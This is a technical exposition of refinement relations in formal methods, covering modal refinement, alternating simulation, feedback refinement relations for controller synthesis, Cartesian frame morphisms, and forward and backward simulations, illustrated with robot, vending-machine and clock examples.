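Let R be a set of pairs of states. R is a modal refinement when every pair (s, t) in R meets a may condition and a must condition:

For a refinement relation R and each pair (s, t) in R, two conditions must hold. If s has a may-transition s –a⇢ s′, then there is a state t′ with t –a⇢ t′ and (s′, t′) in R. If t has a must-transition t –a→ t′, then there is a state s′ with s –a→ s′ and (s′, t′) in R.

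State s modally refines t, written s ⊑ₘ t, when some modal refinement contains (s, t). The may condition means that s allows only behavior t allows, and the must condition means that s requires everything t requires. If states have labels, related states must have the same label. The direction of the symbol again varies between authors. In *On the specification of modal systems* (2024), p ⊑ q means that q refines p.

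Simulation and bisimulation are the two extreme cases of modal refinement. If s is an ordinary system and t has no must steps anywhere, the must condition never applies. The may condition is the definition of simulation, so s ⊑ₘ t exactly when the may steps of t can simulate s. A system that does nothing therefore refines any such t. If s and t are both ordinary systems, the may condition makes R a simulation and the must condition adds the reverse requirement that makes it a bisimulation, so s ⊑ₘ t exactly when s ~ t.

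### A charger and a slippery floor

Suppose a robot has a partial model M₀ of a building. The robot starts in the hall, h. From h, the action "drive" has a must step to c, where the robot is at the charger, and a may step to f, where it has slipped and fallen. From c, a must step "charge" leads to a final state labelled "charged". From f, a may step "rise" leads to c. The model leaves open whether the robot can slip and whether it can get up afterwards.

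The must step to c guarantees that a drive can reach the charger, but the robot may not be able to make this happen on a particular attempt. That depends on who chooses between the outcomes, which alternating simulation takes into account.

An implementation of a modal system is an ordinary system that modally refines it. Every implementation of c behaves like the process charge. The state f has two implementations, 0 and rise.charge. An implementation of h must have a drive transition to charge, and it may also have drive transitions to one or both of the implementations of f. M₀ therefore has four implementations, if we count bisimilar ones as the same.

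| Implementation | Meaning | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive.charge | The robot never slips | yes | yes | no |
| drive.charge + drive.rise.charge | It can slip, but can then get up | yes | yes | yes |
| drive.charge + drive | It can slip, and then stays down | yes | no | no |
| drive.charge + drive.rise.charge + drive | It can get up after some falls but not others | yes | no | no |

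Laboratory tests then show that the robot can always get up. In M₁, the step "rise" is therefore a must step, which removes the two implementations where a fall can be final. Later the robot slips in the hall, so M₂ also makes the step from h to f a must step. M₂ is an ordinary system, and only one implementation remains. In both cases, the relation that pairs each state with itself is a modal refinement. If the owner had laid a rubber mat before the robot ever slipped, the second refinement could have deleted the step to f instead, leaving only drive.charge.

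Modal refinement can split a state of the original model into several, as well as settle which steps exist. In the last implementation in the table, two different states refine f, one where the robot can get up and one where it can't.

### True, false and unknown

A formula of Hennessy–Milner logic can be true, false or unknown in a partial model. For ⟨a⟩φ to be true, some suitable step has to exist in every implementation, so only must steps count. For [a]φ to be true, φ has to hold after every step that an implementation might have, so all may steps count:

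- ⟨a⟩φ is true at s if some must a-step leads to a state where φ is true. It is false if every may a-step leads to a state where φ is false.
- [a]φ is true at s if every may a-step leads to a state where φ is true. It is false if some must a-step leads to a state where φ is false.

In all other cases the value is unknown. Negation exchanges true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. A conjunction is true if both parts are true and false if at least one part is false.

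| Formula | Meaning | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨drive⟩⟨charge⟩true | Some drive reaches the charger | true | true | true |
| [drive][rise]⟨charge⟩true | Whenever the robot gets up after a drive, it can charge | true | true | true |
| [drive](⟨charge⟩true ∨ ⟨rise⟩⟨charge⟩true) | After every drive the robot can charge, if necessary by getting up first | unknown | true | true |
| [drive]⟨charge⟩true | Every drive reaches the charger | unknown | unknown | false |
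| ⟨drive⟩⟨drive⟩true | The robot can drive twice in a row | false | false | false |

In the table, "unknown" sometimes changes to "true" or "false", but "true" and "false" never change. In general, if s ⊑ₘ t, then every formula true at t is true at s, and every formula false at t is false at s. The proof is by induction on the formula. Suppose ⟨a⟩φ is true at t. Then t has a must a-step to some t′ where φ is true. By the must condition, s has a must a-step to some s′ that refines t′, and φ is true at s′ by the induction hypothesis. Now suppose ⟨a⟩φ is false at t, and take any may a-step from s to s′. By the may condition, t has a may a-step to some t′ that s′ refines. Since φ is false at t′, it is false at s′ by the induction hypothesis. Negation only exchanges the two claims, and [a]φ needs no separate case because it is short for ¬⟨a⟩¬φ.

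If s refines a partial model t, every formula that is definitely true or definitely false in t has the same value in s, however deeply ⟨a⟩ and [a] are nested. Plain simulation does not guarantee this for formulas that mix the two operators.

The same applies to temporal properties that combine the universal quantifiers of ACTL* with the existential quantifiers of ECTL*. The property AG EF charged means that the robot can get charged from every reachable state, and it has the same form as the property that failed in the trap example. It is true in a partial model if every state reachable by may steps has a path of must steps to a charged state. It is unknown in M₀, because getting up from f is only a may step. It is true in M₁ and therefore in every refinement of M₁.

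Partial models can also come from abstraction. The coarse system T_f described earlier has a step from one coarse state to another whenever some detailed state in the first has a step into the second. We can keep these as may steps and add a must step wherever every detailed state in the first has such a step. The detailed system then modally refines the coarse one. In the counter program, subtracting one from a positive x gives zero for x = 1 and a positive number for x = 2, so both abstract outcomes are may steps and neither is a must step. The abstract run that wrongly returned 000 depends on one of these may steps, so "The program never returns 000" is unknown in the partial model, whereas it was false in the existential abstraction.

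A state's labels can also be unknown. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) gives each state a set of required labels and a set of permitted ones. In one of its examples, a program assigns y the result of an unspecified function, so the label "y is odd" is permitted at that point but not required. One refinement makes y odd there and another makes it even, and neither refines the other.

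A formula can be unknown even when all implementations agree on it. At f in M₀, ⟨rise⟩true ∨ ¬⟨rise⟩true is unknown because both parts are unknown, although it holds in every ordinary system. Generalised model checking avoids this by checking whether some implementation satisfies φ. If none satisfies ¬φ, all of them satisfy φ. The exact answer takes more computation. Antonik and colleagues point out that, for a specification that every system refines, this amounts to checking whether φ is satisfiable. For CTL and the μ-calculus, the problem is therefore EXPTIME-hard in the size of the formula.

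For LTL, it is easy to check whether all implementations satisfy a formula, because one can check the implementation that includes every may step. Checking whether some implementation satisfies it is much harder, and this problem is complete for doubly exponential time. Beneš, Černá and Křetínský (2011), in *Modal transition systems*, found an error in an earlier method that needed only polynomial space. According to Křetínský, both the method and the software based on it could report a deadlock-free implementation where none existed.

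### Comparing sets of implementations

Refinement can be defined more directly if specifications matter only for the systems they permit. State s thoroughly refines state t when every implementation of s is also an implementation of t. Modal refinement implies thorough refinement because it is transitive, so if i is an implementation of s and s ⊑ₘ t, then i ⊑ₘ t.

The converse fails. Suppose a second engineer models the robot's situation as N₀, which has two kinds of fall. The action "drive" still has a must step to c, but it has may steps to two states, f₁ and f₂. The robot has no steps from f₁, while from f₂ a must step "rise" leads to c. N₀ has the same four implementations as M₀, so each thoroughly refines the other. N₀ also modally refines M₀, because f₁ and f₂ both refine f.

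M₀ does not modally refine N₀. The may step from h to f would have to match one of N₀'s "drive" steps. The state f cannot refine c or f₁, because neither permits "rise", and it cannot refine f₂, because f₂ requires "rise" and f only permits it. Modal refinement requires a single match for f while it is still open whether the robot can get up. In an implementation this is already fixed, so each of its falls has a match in N₀. Bob faced the same problem with the vending machines. Křetínský gives a smaller example of it with only one action.

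A formula can also have different truth values in the two models. The formula [drive](⟨rise⟩true ∨ ¬⟨rise⟩true) is true in N₀ because the availability of "rise" is settled after every drive, but its value is unknown in M₀.

Modal and thorough refinement agree when t is deterministic, meaning that each of its states has at most one may step per action. Each step then has only one possible match, so committing to a match early makes no difference. Both refinements can be checked in polynomial time when t is deterministic. For nondeterministic t, modal refinement can still be checked in polynomial time, but thorough refinement is EXPTIME-complete, even if s is deterministic.

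Since the exact test takes so much computation, Křetínský describes a way to approximate it with two tests, one that can confirm thorough refinement and one that can rule it out. If s ⊑ₘ t, then s thoroughly refines t. The deterministic hull of t is the most specific deterministic system that t refines. If s does not modally refine this hull, then s does not thoroughly refine t. Neither test decides whether M₀ thoroughly refines N₀. The hull of N₀ merges c, f₁ and f₂ into one state where "charge" and "rise" are both optional, and M₀ modally refines this hull but not N₀.

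No polynomial-time relation can agree with thorough refinement on all modal systems, because deciding thorough refinement is EXPTIME-complete. One could instead change which systems count as implementations. Basile (2023), in *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems*, argues that nondeterminism in a modal system can mean either that the designer has not yet chosen an outcome or that the outcome is inherently unpredictable, as with a coin toss. Ordinary modal refinement can turn an optional coin toss into one that always lands heads. Basile's alternative requires an implementation to keep all outcomes of an optional action or none of them.

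For the charger, this distinction would affect the meaning of the may step to f. If slipping is a matter of chance, a refinement that deletes the fall changes the environment instead of adding information about it. But Basile's relation is not yet a usable replacement. Basile shows that it is not transitive and that one system can refine another yet have implementations that the other lacks. The relation has also not been proved complete. The working paper therefore leaves open the problem of finding a sound and complete refinement relation that excludes no valuable implementation.

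Parallel composition has a similar gap. If two components each refine their specifications, their composition refines the composed specification, but the converse can fail. Antonik and colleagues give an implementation of a composed specification that is not a composition of implementations of the component specifications. In 2008 they did not know whether an algorithm could decide if a given implementation can be divided this way.

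### Conflicting requirements

Several people may each write a partial model of the same system. Antonik and colleagues give the example of a measurement system, where one specification covers receiving requests, polling a sensor and reporting the value, and another requires the system to log every value it polls. The two are incompatible as ordinary transition systems because each rules out actions that the other requires. If they are written as modal transition systems, each can permit the actions it does not cover, so a system that receives a request, polls, logs and reports implements both.

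A set of modal transition systems may have no common implementation. Checking whether one exists can be useful when one specification describes a flaw, because if a design and that specification have no common implementation, no system that implements the design has the flaw. An algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for a fixed number of modal systems, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the number of systems is part of the input.

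Mixed transition systems can express conflicts within a single model, because their must steps need not be may steps. Suppose a building manager bans driving in the hall but M₀'s requirement to reach the charger remains. The combined model has a must step "drive" from h but no may step "drive". An implementation would need a drive step to meet the must condition, but the may condition forbids one, so the model has no implementations. Under the rules above, the formula ⟨drive⟩true is both true and false at h, which a three-valued reading does not allow. The model also thoroughly refines every specification, because the empty set of implementations is a subset of every set.

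Some mixed systems with unmatched must steps do have implementations. In an example from Křetínský, a must step a leads to a state that permits both b and c. The may steps for a lead to two other states, one that permits only b and one that permits only c. An implementation needs an a-step whose target fits both the must step and one of the may steps. It therefore has to include an a after which only b's or only c's can follow, a requirement that a modal system with the same steps could not impose.

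A modal system always has an implementation, since one can include all its must steps and leave out the rest. For mixed systems, deciding whether any implementation exists is EXPTIME-complete.

### Requiring one of several steps

May steps also allow an implementation to omit too much. Křetínský describes a server that receives a request and then either processes it directly or queries a database. If both continuations are may steps, an implementation can accept the request and then stop. Making both must steps would rule out a server that always processes requests directly.

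A disjunctive must step leads to a set of alternatives, and every implementation has to include at least one of them. For the server, the set contains the steps "process" and "query". In the counter program, a disjunctive must step can require one of the two outcomes of the subtraction without requiring either one in particular, so an implementation can no longer halt inside the loop. Beneš and colleagues showed that disjunctive must steps do not make modal or thorough refinement harder to decide.

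Křetínský uses a traffic light to show why some specifications need more expressive models. A green light can change to red directly or go through yellow first. A disjunctive must step prevents it from staying green forever, but the light could still change to red or yellow at random, or show yellow only every other time. An exclusive choice removes the random behaviour, but preventing the alternation requires a parameter that permanently fixes whether the light uses yellow.

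These additions make modal refinement harder in theory. The problem rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when steps can have arbitrary Boolean conditions, and to the fourth once there are parameters. In Křetínský's experiments, however, parameters made little difference to running time. A solver for quantified Boolean formulas took about 27 seconds to check random systems of size 200 without parameters, and 26 seconds with five.

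### What refinement cannot add

Suppose the robot discovers a second charger by the window, which it can reach from the hall by the action "dock". M₀ has no may step "dock" at h, so the new model violates the may condition and does not refine M₀. In three-valued terms, ⟨dock⟩true is false at h in M₀, and a false formula stays false in every refinement. During refinement, may steps can become must steps or disappear, but, as Křetínský puts it, "no new transitions are added". The must steps also limit refinement, so a new model without the original charger does not refine M₀ either.

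The floor plan with two separate wings had the same problem when a surveyor found a door between them. If the plan had included a may step from the east wing to the west wing, the survey could have refined it. A must step would have been wrong because it would have required every room in the east wing to have a door to the west wing.

A modeller can allow for unforeseen behaviour by adding a state u with a may step back to itself for every action and with all labels unknown. Every ordinary system with the same actions refines u. If M₁ had a may step "dock" from h to u, adding the newly discovered second charger would be a refinement. But AG EF charged, which was true in M₁, would then be unknown, because nothing guarantees that the robot can get charged from u. The state u also covers only actions that the modeller has already named.

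## Alternating simulation, where agent and environment both choose

In the charger example, the robot chooses to drive, but the environment determines whether the robot slips. Plain simulation and modal refinement don't distinguish these two kinds of choice, so they can't show what the robot can bring about.

Suppose a robot's old model O has a start state and a goal state. From the start, the action "go" always leads to the goal. The new model N₁ adds a third state, in which the robot has fallen and cannot get up. From the start in N₁, "go" can lead to either the goal or the fallen state, but a new action, "crawl", always leads to the goal. N₂ is N₁ without "crawl", and in N₃ the robot can only wait. The action "wait" is available in every state of all four models and changes nothing. Only the goal has a label.

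| New model N | O ⊑ N | N ⊑ O | Can the robot ensure that it reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁: "go" may fail, "crawl" always arrives | yes | no | yes |
| N₂: "go" may fail, no "crawl" | yes | no | no |
| N₃: only "wait" | no | yes | no |

In O the robot can ensure that it reaches the goal. It can still do so in N₁ but not in N₂. Plain simulation gives the same result for N₁ and N₂ in either direction. O ⊑ N₂ holds because N₂ can match "go" with the step on which the robot arrives, as if the robot could choose not to fall. In the other direction, N₃ ⊑ O holds because the new model may drop any of the robot's options, including the only one that reaches the goal.

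### Four quantifiers

A relation that preserves such guarantees has to treat the two kinds of choice differently. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, define one called alternating simulation. In its simplest form, the agent picks an available action and the environment then picks one of that action's outcomes. Every available action has at least one outcome. A set R of pairs of states is an alternating simulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R, the two states have the same label and

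> for every action a available at s, there is an action b available at t such that, for every outcome t′ of b, there is an outcome s′ of a with (s′, t′) in R.

State t alternatingly simulates s, written s ⊑ₐ t, when some alternating simulation contains (s, t). The state s belongs to the old model and t to the new one. The actions a and b can have different names, so the agent may replace an old action with a new one, but the replacement must work for every outcome the environment might choose.

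In the corresponding game, each round has four moves. Alice picks an action in the old model, and Bob picks one in the new model. Alice then picks an outcome of Bob's action, and Bob picks an outcome of hers. Suppose Alice starts with "go" in O. In N₁, Bob answers with "crawl", whose only outcome is the goal, and he matches it with the goal in O. In N₂, he has only "go" and "wait". If he picks "go", Alice picks the outcome where the robot falls, and if he picks "wait", the robot stays at the start. Bob loses in both cases because the only outcome of Alice's action is the goal, and neither of these states has the goal label.

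Thus O ⊑ₐ N₁ holds, but O ⊑ₐ N₂ does not. The relation for N₁ pairs start with start and goal with goal. The fallen state does not need to be paired, because a robot that crawls never reaches it.

Alternating simulation reduces to plain simulation when only the agent or only the environment has choices. If every action has exactly one outcome, the agent makes all the choices, and s ⊑ₐ t means that t simulates s when action names are ignored. If every state has exactly one action, the environment makes all the choices, and s ⊑ₐ t means instead that s simulates t.

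The full definition allows any number of agents. Each agent chooses a set of possible next states, and the system moves to the one state that all the chosen sets share. We can then ask what any group of agents can achieve, treating the other agents as the environment. In an example from Alur and colleagues, two variables x and y start out false and can change only to true. In system M, process a controls x and process b controls y. In system M′, process b controls both variables while both are false. M and M′ have the same steps between states, so they are bisimilar as ordinary transition systems. But in the first step, only a can make x true in M, and only b can in M′.

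Checking alternating simulation between finite systems takes polynomial time, as does checking plain simulation. Alternating simulation in both directions is weaker than alternating bisimulation, as in the plain case.

### What carries over in alternating-time logic

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL*, replaces the path quantifiers of CTL* with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ holds at a state if the agents in A have strategies that guarantee φ on every resulting run, whatever the other agents do. The quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "some run" when A contains every agent and "every run" when A is empty.

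In some formulas, every quantifier is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ and negation applies only to labels. Alur and colleagues prove that s ⊑ₐ t holds exactly when every such formula true at s is also true at t. The two halves of the earlier preservation theorem are the special cases where the agent makes every choice and where it makes none.

The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F goal is true in O and therefore in N₁. So is ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F goal, which means that the robot can act so that it never loses the ability to ensure arrival. The similar property AG EF goal is true in O but false in N₁, where the robot may choose "go" and fall.

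Alternating simulation also does not preserve what the agent is unable to do. If N₁ also had an action "sprint" that might break a vase, O ⊑ₐ N₁ would still hold, because Bob never has to pick "sprint". But the new robot could break a vase, which the old one could not do. Statements of inability instead carry over from the new model to the old.

Alternating trace containment is a weaker relation that suffices for goals without nested quantifiers. It requires that, for each old strategy, there is a new strategy whose possible traces are all possible under the old one. This preserves every formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ in which φ is an LTL formula. Checking it is EXPTIME-complete and takes much more computation than checking alternating simulation. The two relations coincide if, in every state, the labels of the next state determine which move the agent made.

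### More inputs and fewer outputs

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger use alternating simulation to compare software components. Their interface automata describe which inputs a component accepts and which outputs it may emit. A refinement must accept every input the original accepts, and may emit only outputs the original could emit. The same condition applies again after each matched input or output.

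If we treat the component's user as the agent, inputs are the user's actions and outputs are what the environment may return. The new component thus alternatingly simulates the old one from the user's point of view. The inputs must also keep their names. For example, suppose a vending machine accepts coins and then delivers either tea or coffee. A new machine that also accepts cards and always delivers coffee refines it, but a machine that refuses coins does not.

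Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski show in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories* that interface automata correspond to a subset of modal transition systems, on which alternating simulation coincides with modal refinement. Inputs correspond to must steps and outputs to may steps. Because outputs are only allowed, not required, a machine that accepts every coin and never delivers anything also counts as a refinement. Larsen and colleagues generalise interface automata to modal I/O automata, in which a specification can require an output.

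Researchers in model-based testing independently developed similar relations to decide whether a device conforms to its specification. According to Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), all these relations coincide for deterministic systems. They also point out that some earlier comparisons with alternating simulation left out quiescence, the absence of output. A tester who can observe quiescence can distinguish the machine that never delivers from one that does.

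### Carrying a strategy across

If s ⊑ₐ t, the agent can follow an old strategy in the new model by keeping track of an old state alongside the actual new one. At the beginning these are s and t, and each round has four steps:

1. The old strategy prescribes an action a for the old run so far.
2. The relation supplies a matching action b, which the agent performs.
3. The environment chooses an outcome t′ of b, and the agent observes it.
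4. The relation supplies an outcome s′ of a that matches t′. The agent replaces s with s′ and starts the next round.

The recorded old states form a run that the old strategy could have produced. If the strategy guarantees φ, that run satisfies φ, and so does the actual run, because matched states have the same labels. This proves the main case of the preservation theorem, for formulas of the form ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ.

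To carry out these steps, the agent has to remember the old state and observe enough of the new state to choose b and s′. Information that was sufficient in the old model may not be enough in the new one. Suppose the old action "leave" always gets a robot out of a room. In the new model, the exit may be on the left or on the right, and the robot has to turn the correct way. Alternating simulation holds because each version of the room has a suitable action, but a robot that cannot see where the exit is cannot tell which action to choose.

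An agent with limited information needs a uniform strategy, one that prescribes the same action in all states the agent cannot distinguish. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) therefore defines a simulation that translates whole uniform strategies instead of matching actions state by state. The translation works within sets of states that the group's members cannot rule out by common knowledge. The paper assumes agents do not remember past states, and it applies the method to the ThreeBallot voting protocol. For agents that remember what they have observed, *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) uses a bisimulation game with four players, two on each side, one with perfect information and one with imperfect information. Two systems are bisimilar under this game exactly when they satisfy the same ATL formulas, provided that ability is also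 defined through common knowledge.

### Feedback refinement relations

Control engineers face the same problem when they design a controller for a physical system, called the plant. The plant may have infinitely many states, so they build a finite abstraction, find a controller for it, and transfer that controller to the plant. The abstraction corresponds to the old model and the plant to the new one.

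Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) show in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* that alternating simulation is often impractical for this purpose. The controller may need to know the plant's exact state, even if its sensors report only the abstract state. In one of their examples, the abstraction merges two plant states that need different inputs, as in the room with two possible exits.

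The controller may also need more memory. In another example, a single plant state corresponds to two abstract states, and the previous state determines which one the abstraction enters. The abstract controller needs no memory because it applies a different input in each abstract state, but a controller that sees only the plant state has to remember the previous one. In general, the controller has to run the entire abstraction alongside the plant, and an abstraction can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

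A feedback refinement relation avoids both problems by strengthening the two "there is" clauses of alternating simulation. It relates every plant state to at least one abstract state. For each abstract state s and related plant state t, it requires the following:

> every action a available at s is also available at t, and every abstract state related to an outcome of a at t is an outcome of a at s.

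The plant uses the same action as the abstraction, so the choice of b no longer depends on the exact plant state. The controller can also match t′ with any related abstract state, without using the history, because all of them are possible outcomes in the abstraction. It only has to look up an abstract state for the current plant state and apply the abstract controller's action for it. If several abstract states fit because of measurement errors, the controller can use any of them.

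Reissig and colleagues prove that this procedure preserves every linear-time property that the abstract controller guarantees. They also prove the converse, that if the procedure reproduces the abstract behaviour for every abstract controller, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. They apply the method to path planning for an autonomous vehicle and to an aircraft landing.

Under the stricter condition, the robot must apply "go" where the abstract controller does, so it can't make the substitution that preserved the guarantee in N₁, and "go" can now fail. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) instead introduces an interface that converts abstract inputs into concrete ones. It gives an example in which alternating simulation holds but the controller without memory fails, and defines a relation that is necessary and sufficient for such controllers to work.

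Reissig and colleagues write the plant on the left of their relation symbol and the abstraction on the right, whereas *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) puts the abstraction on the left, as ⊑ₐ does.

### Recent work on controller synthesis

Several recent methods use feedback refinement relations as their final step. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) translates requirements from ordinary language into a formal requirement, which it represents as an automaton. It combines the automaton with a finite abstraction of the plant and computes the states from which a controller can win. If the initial state is among them, the feedback refinement relation turns the winning strategy into a controller for the plant. This step preserves the formal requirement, but it can't correct a mistake in the translation.

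*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) uses the same kind of relation to construct safety shields, which restrict another controller to safe actions. The method replaces the safety requirement with a stricter one on the abstract states, computes an abstract controller, and applies it to the plant by lookup. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the same lookup in optimal control.

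Other methods change what counts as a match. For systems whose dynamics preserve an order, *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) compares outputs by order instead of requiring them to be close. This suits lower-closed specifications, such as an upper limit on temperature, where any output lower than an acceptable one is also acceptable. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis* extends alternating simulation to actions with uncertain probabilities. Approximate versions exist for continuous state spaces, and *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) describes the alternating ones as particularly relevant to controller synthesis.

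Under a feedback refinement relation, controllers transfer only from the abstraction to the plant, and the abstraction usually allows more outcomes than the plant does. A failed search for a controller may therefore mean only that the abstraction is too coarse, as with spurious counterexamples. An alternating bisimulation avoids this problem because controllers transfer in both directions, although under an approximate one they do so only within its margin of error.

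### Cartesian frames

Agent foundations has a related concept that compares an agent's options without dividing them into steps. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a choice as a matrix whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are possible environments. The entry a · e is the world that results from option a in environment e. An agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row contains only worlds from that set.

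Let C be a frame with options A and environments E, and let D be a frame over the same worlds with options B and environments F. A morphism from C to D consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that, for every a in A and f in F,

> a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where ⋆ gives the entries of D. The functions go in opposite directions, as in alternating simulation, which starts from an old action but a new outcome.

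*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that if there is a morphism from C to D, the agent of D can ensure everything that the agent of C can ensure. This also follows directly from the definition of a morphism. If row a of C contains only worlds in S, then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f, so row g(a) of D also contains only worlds in S. The same holds for controllable sets, meaning those that the agent can both ensure and prevent.

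In the go and crawl example, suppose the old frame has one environment, in which the agent arrives if it chooses "go". The new frame has two environments, a firm floor and a slippery one. With "go" the agent arrives only on the firm floor, while with "crawl" it arrives on both. A morphism sends "go" to "crawl" and both floors to the old environment. Without "crawl" there is no morphism, because no remaining option lets the agent arrive on both floors.

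The quantifiers are nevertheless different. One round of alternating simulation, with "the same world" as the matching relation, requires that

> for every a there is a b such that, for every f, there is an e with a · e = b ⋆ f.

Here e may depend on both a and f, whereas in a morphism h(f) depends only on f. This weaker condition requires each row of C to have a row in D whose entries all occur in that row of C. It holds exactly when the agent of D can ensure everything that the agent of C can. A morphism is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the agent of D to have this ability.

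Two frames for a traveller show the difference. In C, the bus and train are both on time on a quiet day and both late on a busy day. In D, exactly one of them is late.

| Option | C: quiet day | C: busy day | D: rail fault | D: roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | bus on time | bus late | bus on time | bus late |
| Train | train on time | train late | train late | train on time |

The traveller can ensure the same sets of worlds in both frames, because in each she can decide which vehicle she takes but not whether it is on time. There is still no morphism from C to D. Such a morphism would have to send each vehicle to itself, and C has no column to match D's "rail fault", where the bus is on time and the train is late.

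The missing morphism matters if the traveller learns which environment she is in before she chooses. She can then always be on time in D, but not in C. In C, but not in D, she can ensure that she takes either a punctual bus or a late train. A morphism also preserves what an agent can ensure with such advance knowledge. Given a morphism from C to D, the agent in environment f of D applies g to the option that her policy for C would choose in h(f).

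*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that adding options or removing environments never reduces what an agent can ensure. This is the same principle as accepting more inputs and emitting fewer outputs. But adding an environment can remove a guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can ensure that it carries an umbrella. After the model adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent exists, the agent can ensure only that either the meteor strikes or it carries an umbrella.

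Morphisms are defined only between frames over the same set of worlds. If the new frame's worlds are more detailed than the old frame's, Garrabrant and colleagues use a function p from new worlds to old ones and replace every entry w of the new frame with p(w). One can then look for a morphism from the old frame to this coarser version of the new one.

For processes that last several steps, a row can represent a complete strategy and an entry the resulting trace. The agent can then ensure in a second process everything it can ensure in the first exactly when alternating trace containment holds. But even a morphism between the frames does not show that the agent can still postpone a decision. At the vending machine a.(b + c), the customer can choose her drink after paying, but at a.b + a.c she has to choose as she pays. If she makes every choice herself, both machines give the same frame,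 with one environment and a row for each drink, so there are morphisms in both directions. Alternating simulation distinguishes the machines, because after paying at the second one she can no longer choose between the drinks.

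## Forward and backward simulation, refinement mappings and prophecy variables

The vending machines a.b + a.c and a.(b + c) have the same traces, so if only the possible sequences of events matter, either machine should be accepted as an implementation of the other. But plain simulation holds in only one direction. The same problem arises whenever a specification's hidden state fixes a choice earlier than the implementation does.

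Suppose each state of an implementation S₁ is a pair (e, z) and each state of a specification S₂ is a pair (e, y), where e is visible and z and y are hidden. S₁ implements S₂ if every visible run of S₁ is also a visible run of S₂. Proving this requires taking an arbitrary run (e₀, z₀), (e₁, z₁), … of S₁ and finding hidden states y₀, y₁, … such that (e₀, y₀), (e₁, y₁), … is a run of S₂. In general, each yᵢ can depend on the whole run of S₁, including later steps.

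### Refinement mappings

The proof is much easier if yᵢ depends only on the current state (eᵢ, zᵢ). Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, give the example of a queue that the specification describes as a sequence of elements and the implementation stores in an array. A function can map each state of the array to the sequence it represents.

A function f from the states of S₁ to the states of S₂ is a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

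- f leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
- f takes start states to start states.
- For every step s → s′ of S₁, either f(s) → f(s′) is a step of S₂ or f(s) = f(s′).
- f takes every run that S₁ allows to a run that meets the liveness requirements of S₂.

The first three conditions concern only single states and single steps. The fourth concerns whole runs, but it can often be reduced to local checks.

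For the vending machines, where actions are visible instead of states, such a function shows that a.b + a.c implements a.(b + c). It maps the initial state to the initial state, both b and c to b + c, and 0 to 0.

Abadi and Lamport list three reasons why a correct implementation may have no refinement mapping. The specification may record something that the implementation does not need to store, it may make a choice sooner than necessary, or it may take more steps. As an example of the last, they describe two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One clock advances by one second at each step and the other by ten. Rounding the seconds down to a multiple of ten maps the one-second clock to the ten-second clock. There is no mapping in the other direction, because the ten-second clock changes the minute every six steps and the one-second clock takes sixty.

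This third obstacle disappears if one step of the implementation may match several steps of the specification. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, allow this as long as the visible actions are the same. In the definitions below, "t can do a and reach t′" means that t can reach t′ by a finite run whose only visible action is a. If a is hidden, the run has no visible actions and may be empty.

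### Forward simulation and history variables

Suppose a specification has a hidden three-bit counter that goes up by one at each step and displays only its lowest bit. An implementation that alternately displays 0 and 1, with no hidden state, has the same visible runs. But no function from its two states to the eight counter values is a refinement mapping. For example, if a function maps 0 to 4, it must map 1 to 5. The implementation's next step then returns to the state mapped to 4, while the counter goes from 5 to 6.

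A relation can pair display 0 with all four even values and display 1 with all four odd ones. Lynch and Vaandrager call a relation F between the states of A and B a forward simulation from A to B if it meets two conditions:

A forward simulation from A to B is a relation F between their states that meets two conditions. First, F relates every start state of A to some start state of B. Second, if (s, t) is in F and s –a→ s′, then t can do a and reach some t′ with (s′, t′) in F.

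When there are no hidden steps, forward simulation is plain simulation between whole systems. Every refinement mapping from A to B is a forward simulation that relates each state of A to exactly one state of B.

A designer who prefers functions can instead add a history variable to the implementation, a hidden component that records past steps without affecting what the system can do. In the example, it counts the steps modulo eight, and a refinement mapping then reads the counter value from it. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a forward simulation from A to B exists exactly when one can add history information to A and then find a refinement mapping to B.

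### Backward simulation

The machine a.(b + c) also implements a.b + a.c, but no forward simulation can show this. After a, the machine can still serve either drink, while a.b + a.c can serve only the one on the branch it took. Recording the past does not help either, because the branch must be chosen before the customer orders.

The matching becomes possible if we start at the end of the run, where the order is already known. A relation G between the states of A and B is a backward simulation from A to B if it meets three conditions:

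The relation G relates every state of A to at least one state of B. Every state of B that G relates to a start state of A is a start state of B. If s –a→ s′ in A and (s′, t′) is in G, then B has a state t with (s, t) in G that can do a and reach t′.

For the vending machines, with A = a.(b + c) and B = a.b + a.c, this relation works:

> G = {(a.(b + c), a.b + a.c), (b + c, b), (b + c, c), (0, 0)}

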